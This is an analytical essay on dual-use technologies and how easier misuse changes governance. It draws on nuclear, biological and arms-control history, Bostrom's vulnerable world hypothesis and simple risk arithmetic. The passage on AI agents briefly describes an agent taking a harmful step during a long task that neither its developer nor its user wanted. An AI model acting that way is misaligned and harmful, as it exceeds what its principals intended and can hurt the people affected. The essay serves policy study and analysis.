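# Dual-use technologies and how easier misuse changes the governance of AI

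## What dual use, misuse and ease of misuse mean

A dual-use technology has both beneficial and destructive uses. Nuclear fission is the usual example. When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction at a steady rate and turns the heat into electricity, while in a bomb the reaction runs away within about a millionth of a second. Both use the same physics and much of the same equipment. Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can keep enriching it until it is usable in a weapon. A reactor that burns uranium fuel also makes plutonium, the other common bomb material.

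In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a study of how countries might jointly control atomic energy, a board of advisers to the US government described peaceful development and bomb development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". They wrote that competent scientists throughout the world already knew the main findings, and that a bomb requires the same industry people everywhere use to try to raise their standard of living. If a country promised not to build bombs but kept its own atomic industry, its neighbours would have only its word to rely on, and the advisers expected them to doubt it.

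### Two senses of the term

Export law uses "dual-use" differently, for items that have both civilian and military uses. The EU's regulation follows this definition and covers software as well as goods, according to *Dual-use export controls*, a summary in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex. Items that need a licence before they leave the EU include nuclear materials and equipment, electronics, computers, lasers and navigation gear. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses such exports. Its page *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* contrasts civil applications with military ones, but also with terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, which makes the definition somewhat wider than civilian versus military. The EU's controls have widened too. *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force* (Digital Watch, 2021) reports that the current regulation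 added controls on surveillance technology that a buyer might use for internal repression, which police forces carry out more often than armies.

Biologists and ethicists mostly use "dual-use" to describe things with both beneficial and harmful uses. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) applies the term to the knowledge, methods and products of legitimate research that somebody may appropriate for harmful purposes. This differs from the export lawyers' distinction between civilian and military uses, because a harmful use need not be military and a military use need not be harmful. Miller and Selgelid (2007) give an example of each in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*. A drug supplier that released a pathogen in order to sell the cure would do great harm with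 no army involved. An army that studies how a pathogen spreads through the air, purely to protect people against an enemy known to be planning such an attack, may well be doing good. The beneficial–harmful sense is more useful for questions about misuse because it covers criminals and lone attackers as well as states.

The drawback of a broad definition of dual use is that nearly everything qualifies. A kitchen knife has a harmful use, but nobody proposes to regulate knives as strictly as plutonium, partly because plutonium can do far more harm. WHO's narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", also considers ease of misuse. It covers research that a person could easily misapply to do harm, with little or no modification. So deciding which technologies deserve the label already involves judging how easy they are to misuse.

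The label's scope has also changed. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, earlier policy tried to stop the spread of technologies and materials, while *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 American policy report, treated research itself as the concern. This matters because a customs officer can stop a centrifuge at a border but not a published method.

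### The dual-use dilemma

In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas describes the dual-use dilemma as one faced by a scientist deciding whether to produce or release something with good and bad uses. The scientist cannot eliminate the risk of bad use without also making good use less likely, so it is unclear what would be right. This uncertainty is part of the definition. Kitchen knives also involve a trade-off, but they pose no dilemma because the right choice is obvious. Douglas's later article, *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014), requires that the risk be high enough to put the permissibility of the project in doubt.

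Douglas works through a simplified case. A scientist is considering whether to find out how an influenza virus could become transmissible between people through the air. The knowledge has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 per cent chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000. If the scientist does nothing, neither happens. Douglas lists the four possible combinations and weights each by its probability, which comes to the same thing as

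$$0.5 \times 5{,}000 - 0.05 \times 100{,}000 = -2{,}500.$$

On average the project costs 2,500 lives, and on this way of reckoning the scientist should leave it alone. Most of the argument hangs on the 5 per cent. At 2.5 per cent the two sides balance, and below that the project saves lives on average. Anything that makes an attack easier pushes the figure up, and can turn research that was worth doing into research that was not, although nothing about the research or the vaccine has changed. (The numbers are invented, of course. Real cases have many more outcomes, as Douglas says, and it is doubtful that anyone could estimate the chance of an attack well enough to tell 2 per cent from 5.)

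A scientist usually has options between publishing a result in full and withholding it, such as publishing part of it or showing it only to selected readers. These options are of limited help, because those that make the good use more likely tend to make the bad use more likely too. With nuclear fission, for example, a country that gives up enrichment and buys its reactor fuel abroad moves further from a bomb but loses some control over its energy supply. Someone else may also make the discovery anyway, in which case withholding it loses some of the benefit and gains only a delay. The advisers of 1946 took this view of atomic secrets.

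Scientists have often responded by denying that the choice is theirs to make. Douglas calls this view scientific isolationism. It holds, roughly, that scientists may make scientific decisions without morally judging the likely uses of the knowledge. When they act on it, in practice a funder, a journal or a government has to weigh those uses instead.

### The parts of ease

How easy a technology is to misuse depends on several factors. A person who wants to do harm with it has to know how it works, get the materials and equipment, and have the practical skill to use them. Skill is different from knowledge, since someone can read every textbook on surgery and still be unable to operate. All of this takes money and time, and the person may be caught before or after the act.

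Colour printers have made forging banknotes easier in some ways but not others. Forgery once took a skilled engraver and long work on a metal plate. Now someone with hardly any skill can copy the picture in minutes with a scanner and a home printer. But the right materials are still hard to get, since real notes are made of special paper or plastic, with watermarks or threads that stationers don't sell. The printer also doesn't much reduce the chance of being caught, because the forger still has to hand the note to a cashier, who may hold it up to the light. Banknote designers have therefore concentrated on features that a printer cannot reproduce.

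Miller and Selgelid describe the same unevenness in a far more serious case. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had accidentally made a deadlier mousepox virus. Parts of Australia suffer from plagues of mice, and the scientists had spliced a single foreign gene into a mild mousepox virus in the hope that it would spread among the animals and make them infertile. The altered virus killed mice with natural resistance to mousepox as well as vaccinated mice. The worry was that the same change might let smallpox overcome the human vaccine. The technique was within reach of many people, because it was in standard textbooks and needed no extraordinary equipment, but the smallpox virus officially exists in only two secure facilities in the world.

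This protection lasts only while the difficult step remains difficult. In 2007, Miller and Selgelid expected that a would-be terrorist might one day buy a bench-top machine and assemble a virus from its genetic sequence instead of stealing a sample, but they counted most laboratory workers' lack of know-how among the remaining obstacles. *Consent and its discontents* notes that progress in DNA synthesis has since made some viral genomes cheap and quick to produce. In a story set in 2030, Douglas imagines a scientist who finds a cheap way to make synthetic viruses on obsolete machines that every major military and terrorist group already has. The method would bring new medical treatments within reach of poor countries, but a single malevolent user could devastate humanity with it.

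An attacker needs all the parts at once, so the hardest one to get matters most. The others can become much easier with little visible effect, but making the hardest one easier makes a large difference. For fission weapons, the hardest part has been the material. The basic science has been public since the 1940s, but enriched uranium and plutonium are still scarce and costly to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment imagines a world without that obstacle. The parts can also substitute for one another to some extent. Attackers with money can hire skilled people, those with less money can take more time, and those who don't care about being caught afterwards can skip much of the work of hiding. A claim that an invention "makes misuse easier" therefore means little until we know which part it affects and whether that part was the obstacle.

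### Misuse, negligence and accident

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses the technology to cause. An accident is harm that nobody using or running the technology intended. Negligence is a failure to take proper care. Harm caused by negligence is still an accident because the operator did not intend it, even though someone is to blame.

A release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant can be misuse or an accident, even if the people downwind receive the same dose. It is misuse if an employee released the material to poison the town. It is an accident through negligence if the crew skipped a required inspection of a valve that then failed, and simply an accident if the valve failed in a way that no reasonable inspection would have caught.

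Usage varies a good deal. WHO speaks of "inadvertent" as well as deliberate misuse, and *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* counts any unethical application of research as misuse, malicious or not. There is a practical reason for keeping the word for intended harm, and the people who run dangerous facilities have long acted on it. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, treats nuclear security as a matter of theft, sabotage, illegal transfer and other malicious acts, and keeps it apart from nuclear safety, which has to do with accidents. Laboratories have a similar pair of terms. In WHO's definitions, biosafety prevents unintentional exposure and release, while biosecurity guards against theft and misuse. (The line is not perfectly clean: WHO puts plain loss of material under biosecurity.)

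Misuse and accidents call for different remedies. Deterrence, where it works, changes what people choose to do, and vetting keeps people with bad intentions away from dangerous technology. Neither prevents a valve from failing. To guard against accidents, regulators have to rely on measures such as backup systems, containment buildings and limits on how much dangerous material is kept in one place. Fines and lawsuits can reduce negligence by making carelessness expensive, but a background check for hostile motives won't identify someone who is merely careless. Some measures help against both accidents and attacks, such as a strong containment building, which is useful whatever the cause of a leak. But because attackers look for weak points in the defences, a long record without failures is better evidence about future accidents than about future attacks.

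Dual-use research also makes it harder to decide whose intentions to examine. Miller and Selgelid distinguish the original researchers, who typically intend only good, from secondary users, who use the results for other purposes. Vetting the researchers does little about the secondary users, whom regulators may never meet if the method is published. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), many researchers may not fully recognize that their work has harmful uses.

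### Terms for artificial intelligence

General-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, raise these questions most sharply. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. What a model learns in training is stored as numbers called weights, or parameters. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can run or alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and can refuse requests or cut off users. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* (2026) says that the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, found misuse harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models.

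An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser or a command line, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports experts' findings that one such agent finished among the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025, and that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs. Skill is only one part of ease of misuse, so the finding about these tools doesn't show whether the other parts have changed.

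*Double-edged tech*, published by the think tank CFG in 2024, found no international consensus on whether to call AI dual-use. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, applied the term to general-purpose models, while the EU's AI Act did not use it. AI is fairly clearly dual-use in the sense of having both beneficial and harmful uses, since a model that finds flaws in software can help both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in.

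AI agents make it harder to distinguish misuse from accidents. During a long and apparently purposeful task, an agent can take a harmful step that neither its developer nor its user wanted. This is an accident under the definitions above, which depend on the intentions of the people who use or run the system. A regulator who considers only malicious users will miss such accidents.

Three questions about governance remain. First, when misuse gets easier, how much does the danger grow, and which controls still work? Second, what makes the public more or less willing to tolerate those controls? Third, how far do answers from nuclear technology, biology and encryption apply to AI, where the software is far easier to copy than enriched uranium and some of the harm may be unintended?

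## How easier misuse raises the risk

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) retells the story with one fact changed. In this "easy nukes" version, a bomb can be made with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass, without enriched uranium or plutonium.

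Szilard sees the danger and wants to keep the idea secret, but other physicists are bound to have it too. If he asks them to stop publishing without telling them why, few will listen, and if he tells them why, more people will know the secret. Suppose he and Albert Einstein convince the American government, which bans nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. Dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason for the ban, and some would guess right. One of them might show off by telling a colleague, or publish the secret in protest, and scientists abroad would discover it anyway.

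The government could instead try to confiscate glass and batteries across the whole country, but the political will to do so would probably come only after several cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, cities are abandoned, there is no glass or electricity, and police carry out frequent raids and execute people on the spot for owning banned materials. In his pessimistic ending, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more. In reality, the scarcity of bomb material, which nobody planned, has helped to keep nuclear weapons to nine states.

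### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

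In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that require states to cooperate against their vital interests. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

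Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability is "easy nukes". A Type-1 technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the few people who would use it for mass destruction (the "apocalyptic residual") make devastation extremely likely. The motive can stay very rare, provided the capability spreads widely enough to reach the few people who have it. His other types cover accidental devastation and cases where states or ordinary people have strong incentives to do the harm.

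Bostrom compares three scenarios to show that ease alone does not determine whether a technology is a Type-1 vulnerability. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which clearly qualifies. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. A well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so Bostrom thinks this might not quite qualify. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team also needs a year, but it makes a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. This qualifies because one team is enough, and Bostrom expects that some team would succeed within a few years.

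A Type-1 vulnerability exists if it is extremely easy to do moderate harm, which can mean destroying a city, or moderately easy to do extreme harm. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, no single person could ruin civilization, because building hundreds of bombs and moving them unnoticed to hundreds of cities would still be very difficult. Hundreds of people would each have to destroy one city. But they would not need to coordinate or even know of one another, and Bostrom thinks it plausible that that many people would do this.

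### The arithmetic of incidents

Bostrom appeals to the law of large numbers here without doing the sum, which is short. Let *N* be the number of people able to make an attempt, *p* the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of incidents a year is

$$\lambda = N \times p \times s.$$

Each able person gets through the year without causing an incident with probability 1 − *ps*. If they act independently, the chance that all of them do is (1 − *ps*) multiplied by itself *N* times, which for small *ps* is very nearly exp(−λ). The chance of at least one incident is therefore

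$$1 - e^{-\lambda}.$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one able person in a million tries each year and that 10 per cent of attempts succeed.

| People able | Expected incidents a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Same chance with half the people excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

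If a thousand people were able to cause an incident, centuries could pass without one. With a million, the chance of at least one within ten years is 63 per cent. As the number of able people rises further, the yearly chance soon approaches 100 per cent, but the expected number of incidents keeps growing. If everyone on Earth were able, there would be about 800 incidents a year at the same rate, which is roughly the easy nukes scenario. For bio-doom, the third column matters more because even one incident is too many.

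An easier method can raise all three factors at once. More people are able to cause harm, more of their attempts succeed, and more of them may try, since someone in a rage might carry out a plan that takes an afternoon but give up on one that takes a year. If an invention makes ten times as many people able and doubles their success rate, expected incidents rise twentyfold. Because the factors multiply, even a fairly gradual drop in difficulty can sharply increase the danger.

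The weakest figure is *p*. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or some 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that no threat of punishment would deter. But that is a share of the population, while *p* is a yearly rate, and someone may hold such wishes for decades without acting on them. The rate also depends on the weapon. Bostrom points out that malicious hackers have some of the motives he has in mind, such as extortion, ideology and curiosity, but that surely far fewer people would use a nuclear bomb than would break into a computer. The first people to gain the ability are usually trained specialists with jobs, and nobody has good data on whether they are more or less inclined to mass murder than the average person.

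*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* estimates extinction risk by extrapolating from data on past terrorism with biological and chemical weapons. In that data, an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. If the pattern holds for larger attacks and there is one attack a year, the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than five billion people is 0.000014. If a tenth of such attacks led to human extinction, the yearly risk of extinction would be about 1.4 in a million. The paper describes this method as "naive", which is fair because it extends the pattern to attacks millions of times deadlier than any on record and assumes that attackers' abilities stay the same, when easier misuse would change them.

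### When a restriction is worth its cost

Suppose a rule excludes half of the people able to cause an incident, and each incident would kill 10,000. With the figures above and a million people able, the rule saves an average of 500 lives a year. With 1,000 able, it saves one life every two years. If the rule also slows medical research that would have saved 100 lives a year, it saves far more lives than it loses when a million people are able, but loses far more than it saves when only 1,000 are. The gains and losses are equal at 200,000 able people. As in Douglas's influenza example, the judgment about a piece of research can change even when the research doesn't.

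That calculation holds the forgone benefit fixed, but a rule that excludes half a million people from a useful technology usually prevents more benefit than one that excludes five hundred. If every excluded person would have produced the same benefit, the number of people cancels out, and the rule is worth having only if the expected harm per person (*p* × *s* × the harm of an incident) exceeds the benefit per person. Wider access alone is then no reason for restriction, although a higher success rate still is. A growing number of users strengthens the case for restriction mainly when a few specialists produce most of the benefit and the newcomers add mostly risk.

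When a single incident would be ruinous, the chance of at least one matters more than the average number. The table's last column shows the effect of halving the number of able people. With a million able, it nearly halves the chance of disaster, but with 100 million, it only lowers the chance from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent. Getting back to the 9.5 per cent chance that comes with a million able people would take a rule that excluded 99 people in every 100. Halving the number helps most between these two cases, at about 1.4 expected incidents a year, where it cuts the chance of disaster from 75 to 50 per cent.

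Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about motives. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. We don't know how destructive a black ball would be, or how many willing people it would take to devastate civilization. He treats a technology that lets an average person kill a million people as roughly as likely as one that lets them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number of people required lies between the old size and the new one. On a logarithmic scale, that gap is about a third of a tenfold step, or 7 or 8 per cent of a range of four such steps.

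All of this assumes that the people a rule excludes are as dangerous as those it leaves alone. If a licence requirement deters hobbyists while determined attackers forge the paperwork, it reduces the number of people with access far more than it reduces the risk. The opposite can also happen. Bostrom thinks that screening job applicants could noticeably reduce the risk in the early years of a dangerous technology, when perhaps only the staff of one type of laboratory can use it.

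### Which attackers matter most

The success rate *s* averages over actors with very different abilities, from teenagers to governments. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether the many actors with few resources or the few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. They model an attack as a chain of steps and assume that the attacker must complete every one. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024), which borrows the chain, lists six steps: insight (the intent), idea (a plan), sequence (biological data), biosystem (the physical pathogen), testing and dispersal.

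*Who Should We Fear More* assumes that power follows a power law, with very many weak actors and very few strong ones. An actor's chance of completing each step of an attack rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from nearly zero to nearly one. If an attack that required many steps did happen, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

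An invented example shows why. One strong actor passes each step 90 per cent of the time, and 100,000 weak actors each pass 10 per cent of the time. With six steps, the strong actor succeeds with probability 0.53, and the weak actors together can expect 0.1 successes. Each step stops nine in ten of the weak actors who reach it, so removing one step raises their expected successes tenfold, to 1, while the strong actor's probability rises only to 0.59. With three steps left, the strong actor's probability is 0.73, and the weak actors can expect 100 successes.

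Easier misuse matters for policy because it can change who poses the danger before it makes the danger much larger. A state can watch a few hostile governments in ways that it cannot watch 100,000 people. A report on biological harm by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a state also has more chances to step in when causing harm takes many steps.

In the model, too, the hardest step limits attackers the most. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* gives rough ratings, which it calls notional, of how likely an attacker is to get through each step. It rates success as likely for insight, idea and sequence, unlikely for biosystem and testing, and in between for dispersal. If those ratings are right, a tool that only helps people plan or look things up removes obstacles that were stopping hardly anyone.

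Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, takes this much further. He argues that for any agent capable of global catastrophe, one kind of testing is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it, and that neither better biotechnology nor AI makes it much easier, so only a malicious actor with great resources could succeed. Montague would drop controls on large numbers of biologists and put the effort into intelligence work, since a programme that big leaves traces. He says this corrects Sandberg and Nelson, who, as he reads them, attribute most of the danger to amateurs. Their abstract says nearly the reverse, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks and is about whether the hardest step will stay hard. Montague says he offers theory because empirical data are lacking, and his ratios are estimates, not measurements.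 He also largely leaves out smaller attacks.

### Barriers that remain once the method is known

The computer scientist Bill Joy raised the worry almost two decades before Bostrom. In his magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. In a passage reproduced on a University of Washington course page, he predicted that individuals and small groups could cause disasters with these technologies without large facilities or rare raw materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he spoke of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

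For biology, at least, the claim that "knowledge alone" enables misuse was too strong. In *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview in the journal CTC Sentinel, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy lists three obstacles to a biological attack. People inherit a cultural prohibition against using disease as a weapon, beginners find biology hard, and laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people have historically gained through something like an apprenticeship.

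The history of weapons programmes points the same way. Eukaryote Writes Blog summarises a book by Ouagrham-Gormley on the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African biological programmes and on that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. All of them spent heavily and got little of military value. Part of the trouble was that important skills lived in particular people's heads, and part was secrecy. When few people may know about a project, its managers have to take their subordinates' results on trust. The more an attacker hides, the worse the work is likely to go. (The blogger found the conclusions tempting but had not checked the historical section.)

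Aum Shinrikyo is the case closest to Bostrom's fears because it was a private group that wanted mass death. It sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks it would probably have used them. Its attempted anthrax attacks in 1993 failed, so a group with money, time and intent could still have a very low *s*. But the failure did not remove the group's motive. It turned to a weapon it could manage, and two years later its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people.

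These past failures are good evidence that judging the danger by access to information and equipment overstated it in the twentieth century. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) likewise lists as one of the field's "myths" the idea that do-it-yourself biology gives terrorists the tools they need. But the sample is only a handful of programmes, all of which used the methods of their day. Tacit knowledge can also become less of a barrier, for instance when a company turns a delicate procedure into a kit. We can infer from the failures that *s* was low, but much less about how long it will stay low.

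### Attempts that are not independent

The formula for the chance of at least one incident assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers can be influenced by news of earlier attacks. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack of this kind the idea would be familiar everywhere, and copycats would follow. Incidents would then come in clusters. If the average stays at 0.1 a year but incidents come in fives, the chance of any incident in a given year falls from 9.5 to about 2 per cent, but the rare bad year is five times as bad. Copycats may also raise the average, though an attack also alerts the police and shows them what to look for, which tends to lower it.

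Attempts can also fail for a shared reason. Suppose we put the success rate at 10 per cent because we think it is equally likely to be 20 per cent or zero, where zero means that an obstacle nobody has noticed yet stops every attempt. With 100 million people capable of misuse, the average is still 10 incidents a year, but the chance of at least one falls from 99.995 per cent to about 50 per cent. Large numbers make disaster nearly certain only if we are sure that each attempt has some chance of working. The near-certainties in the table are therefore much less reliable than its smaller figures.

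### Cheaper defence

Progress in a dangerous field often helps defenders too. Montague notes that the biotechnology that makes an attacker's early steps easier also helps people respond to an outbreak. Defence can lower *s* or reduce the harm of each incident. If attacks become ten times as frequent but each does a tenth of the damage, the expected harm stays the same. The two quantities also interact. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* points out that a more dangerous pathogen may be harder to obtain, and that a more severe outbreak may bring a stronger public health response.

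In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability closes once protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep the damage within acceptable limits. He doubts that every vulnerability will close, and suggests that adequate protection against nuclear explosions may be impossible. Even if a defence arrives five years after an attack becomes easy, the worst damage can happen before then.

### Recipes for ruin and the Friendly World

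Whether the urn holds a black ball remains a matter of judgement. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, easily executed and immensely destructive recipes that are nearly impossible to govern. He proposes the Friendly World Hypothesis as a rough opposite to Bostrom's view. Under this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. He deliberately avoids making it the strict negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, and sees a continuum of positions between the two.

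Nielsen disputes the argument that humanity's survival so far shows that ruin is hard to cause. He replies that accidental discovery covers only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry, said he spoke as an expert in explosives when he declared that the atomic bomb would never go off. He did have that expertise, but the bomb relied on new physics.

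Nielsen also imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so someone who learned enough chemistry could start a fire that spread across the planet. Until then, the danger would seem absurd. Nielsen says he has made only basic checks on the chemistry. The example shows how a civilization could have an excellent safety record for a long time even though an undiscovered recipe for ruin existed, but it does not make such recipes any more likely on Earth.

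He once thought that the laws of physics and current technology determined whether such recipes exist, but later found this too simple. Whether a molecule can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. Fire is much less dangerous in a town with fire-retardant materials, a fire brigade and building laws than in one without them. A recipe that would ruin one society might therefore do limited damage in another, and how much it would damage ours depends partly on what people build before anyone finds it.

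## What makes a dual-use technology controllable

Real nuclear bombs, unlike the one in Bostrom's story, needed scarce material that governments could guard. But a country that gives up a weapon also wants to know that its rivals have done the same, which it can learn only by inspecting factories and laboratories that the rivals would prefer to keep private.

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a theory about when states can overcome this difficulty. They point out that calling a technology dual-use explains little, because every modern arms control agreement has limited something with civilian uses. Their theory depends on two properties that vary between technologies, distinguishability and integration.

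### Monitoring and secrets

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship has large guns and heavy armour that no cargo ship carries, whereas many military drones look just like civilian ones. Besides appearance, observers can check whether weapons makers develop the technology differently from civilian firms, how armed forces deploy it, and how long it would take to convert a civilian version to military use. When these signs are unclear, a government can build weapons while claiming the work is peaceful, so its partners will demand closer monitoring before they sign an agreement.

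Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It determines how much an inspector learns beyond what the agreement covers. An inspector checking that a commercial drone factory isn't building armed drones will also see power systems that competitors would like to copy, and will learn something about how many other kinds of military drones the country could produce in a war. An inspector at a uranium plant learns very little about unrelated military production, such as tank manufacturing.

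Inspections make up for poor distinguishability, but high integration makes them dangerous to accept. The two properties combine in four ways.

| | Low integration (few uses) | High integration (many uses) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to a deal. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspections would expose secrets, but states can mostly do without them. Example: warships |
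| **Hard to distinguish** | A deal needs intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate. Example: nuclear material | The "dead zone": a deal needs inspections that states cannot tolerate. Example: satellites since 1970 |

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 show how an arms control agreement can work without inspectors. They limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers and left each power to check on the others through its own intelligence services. This was feasible because warships were built by a visibly different process from merchant ships. Relying on intelligence services also kept foreign inspectors out of shipyards where they could have studied every other vessel under construction.

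Long-range rockets are a more informative case because they changed category. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union launched satellites and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the Soviets were putting missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements limited the missiles. Rockets had few uses throughout this period, so the only change was that missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart.

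The superpowers' motives had also changed, since by then they had roughly equal arsenals and had been through the Cuban missile crisis. Spy satellites had improved too. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the new ability to tell the rockets apart to physical differences between them. This is good evidence that being able to distinguish the rockets removed an obstacle, but it doesn't show whether the two governments would have signed without the other changes.

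Satellites moved into the dead zone, where a ban is hard to verify and inspection reveals too much. Early satellites did few jobs, and American analysts could usually tell what each was for, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. In the 1970s spacecraft learned to manoeuvre and dock, which meant that a craft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage one. The Soviets asked for the American Space Shuttle to be treated as an anti-satellite weapon. Ordinary military units and commercial shipping also came to depend on satellites, so inspections would reveal far more. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the information inspectors gained might create an unacceptable risk.

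### How far the evidence goes

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, a list meant to include every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. Some changed category over time, so there are 29 cases. Sixteen are in the same category as warships, and six are in the nuclear category. Five are in the dead zone (cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites since 1970), and only two are in the most favourable category.

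In the dead zone, states reached only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe still count it as support for the theory because nobody can verify compliance. Among technologies that are hard to distinguish but have few uses, states reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons. They reached none on early firearms, hypersonic vehicles or, in 1964, rockets. Vaynman and Volpe treat firearms and hypersonic vehicles as neutral cases because states had other reasons not to want a deal.

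The pattern is suggestive, but the test is less rigorous than the numbers make it look. Vaynman and Volpe, who proposed the theory, also rated each technology high or low, and the most favourable category has too few cases to support much. A treaty without verification counts as a success for satellites in 1967, because intelligence was good enough, but as a flawed institution for biology, because intelligence wasn't. Both readings are reasonable, but they rely heavily on judgement after the event. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology makes agreements easier or harder, other things being equal.

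They also leave out components, manufacturing methods and supporting technologies such as code-making. Most of these would fall in the dead zone and have no treaties, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. But states often had little to gain from limiting these technologies anyway.

A larger limit, for anyone worried about easier misuse, is that the theory concerns governments that check on one another, whereas terrorists and criminals don't sign treaties. Stopping them depends on whether there is a chokepoint, a scarce input that destructive use requires and that authorities can control. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, surveys attempts to ban or restrict technologies, from margarine to nuclear weapons, and finds that they tend to work when the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one body can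 decide and enforce. They tend to fail for things that people badly want and can make cheaply in private, such as recreational drugs.

His example of online gambling in the US shows that a chokepoint can lie outside the activity being controlled. A 2006 law barred American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, rather than targeting the sites themselves. Like every other ban in the survey, it was not completely effective. Determined gamblers could get around it, but a large market aimed at Americans never developed.

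### Nuclear material

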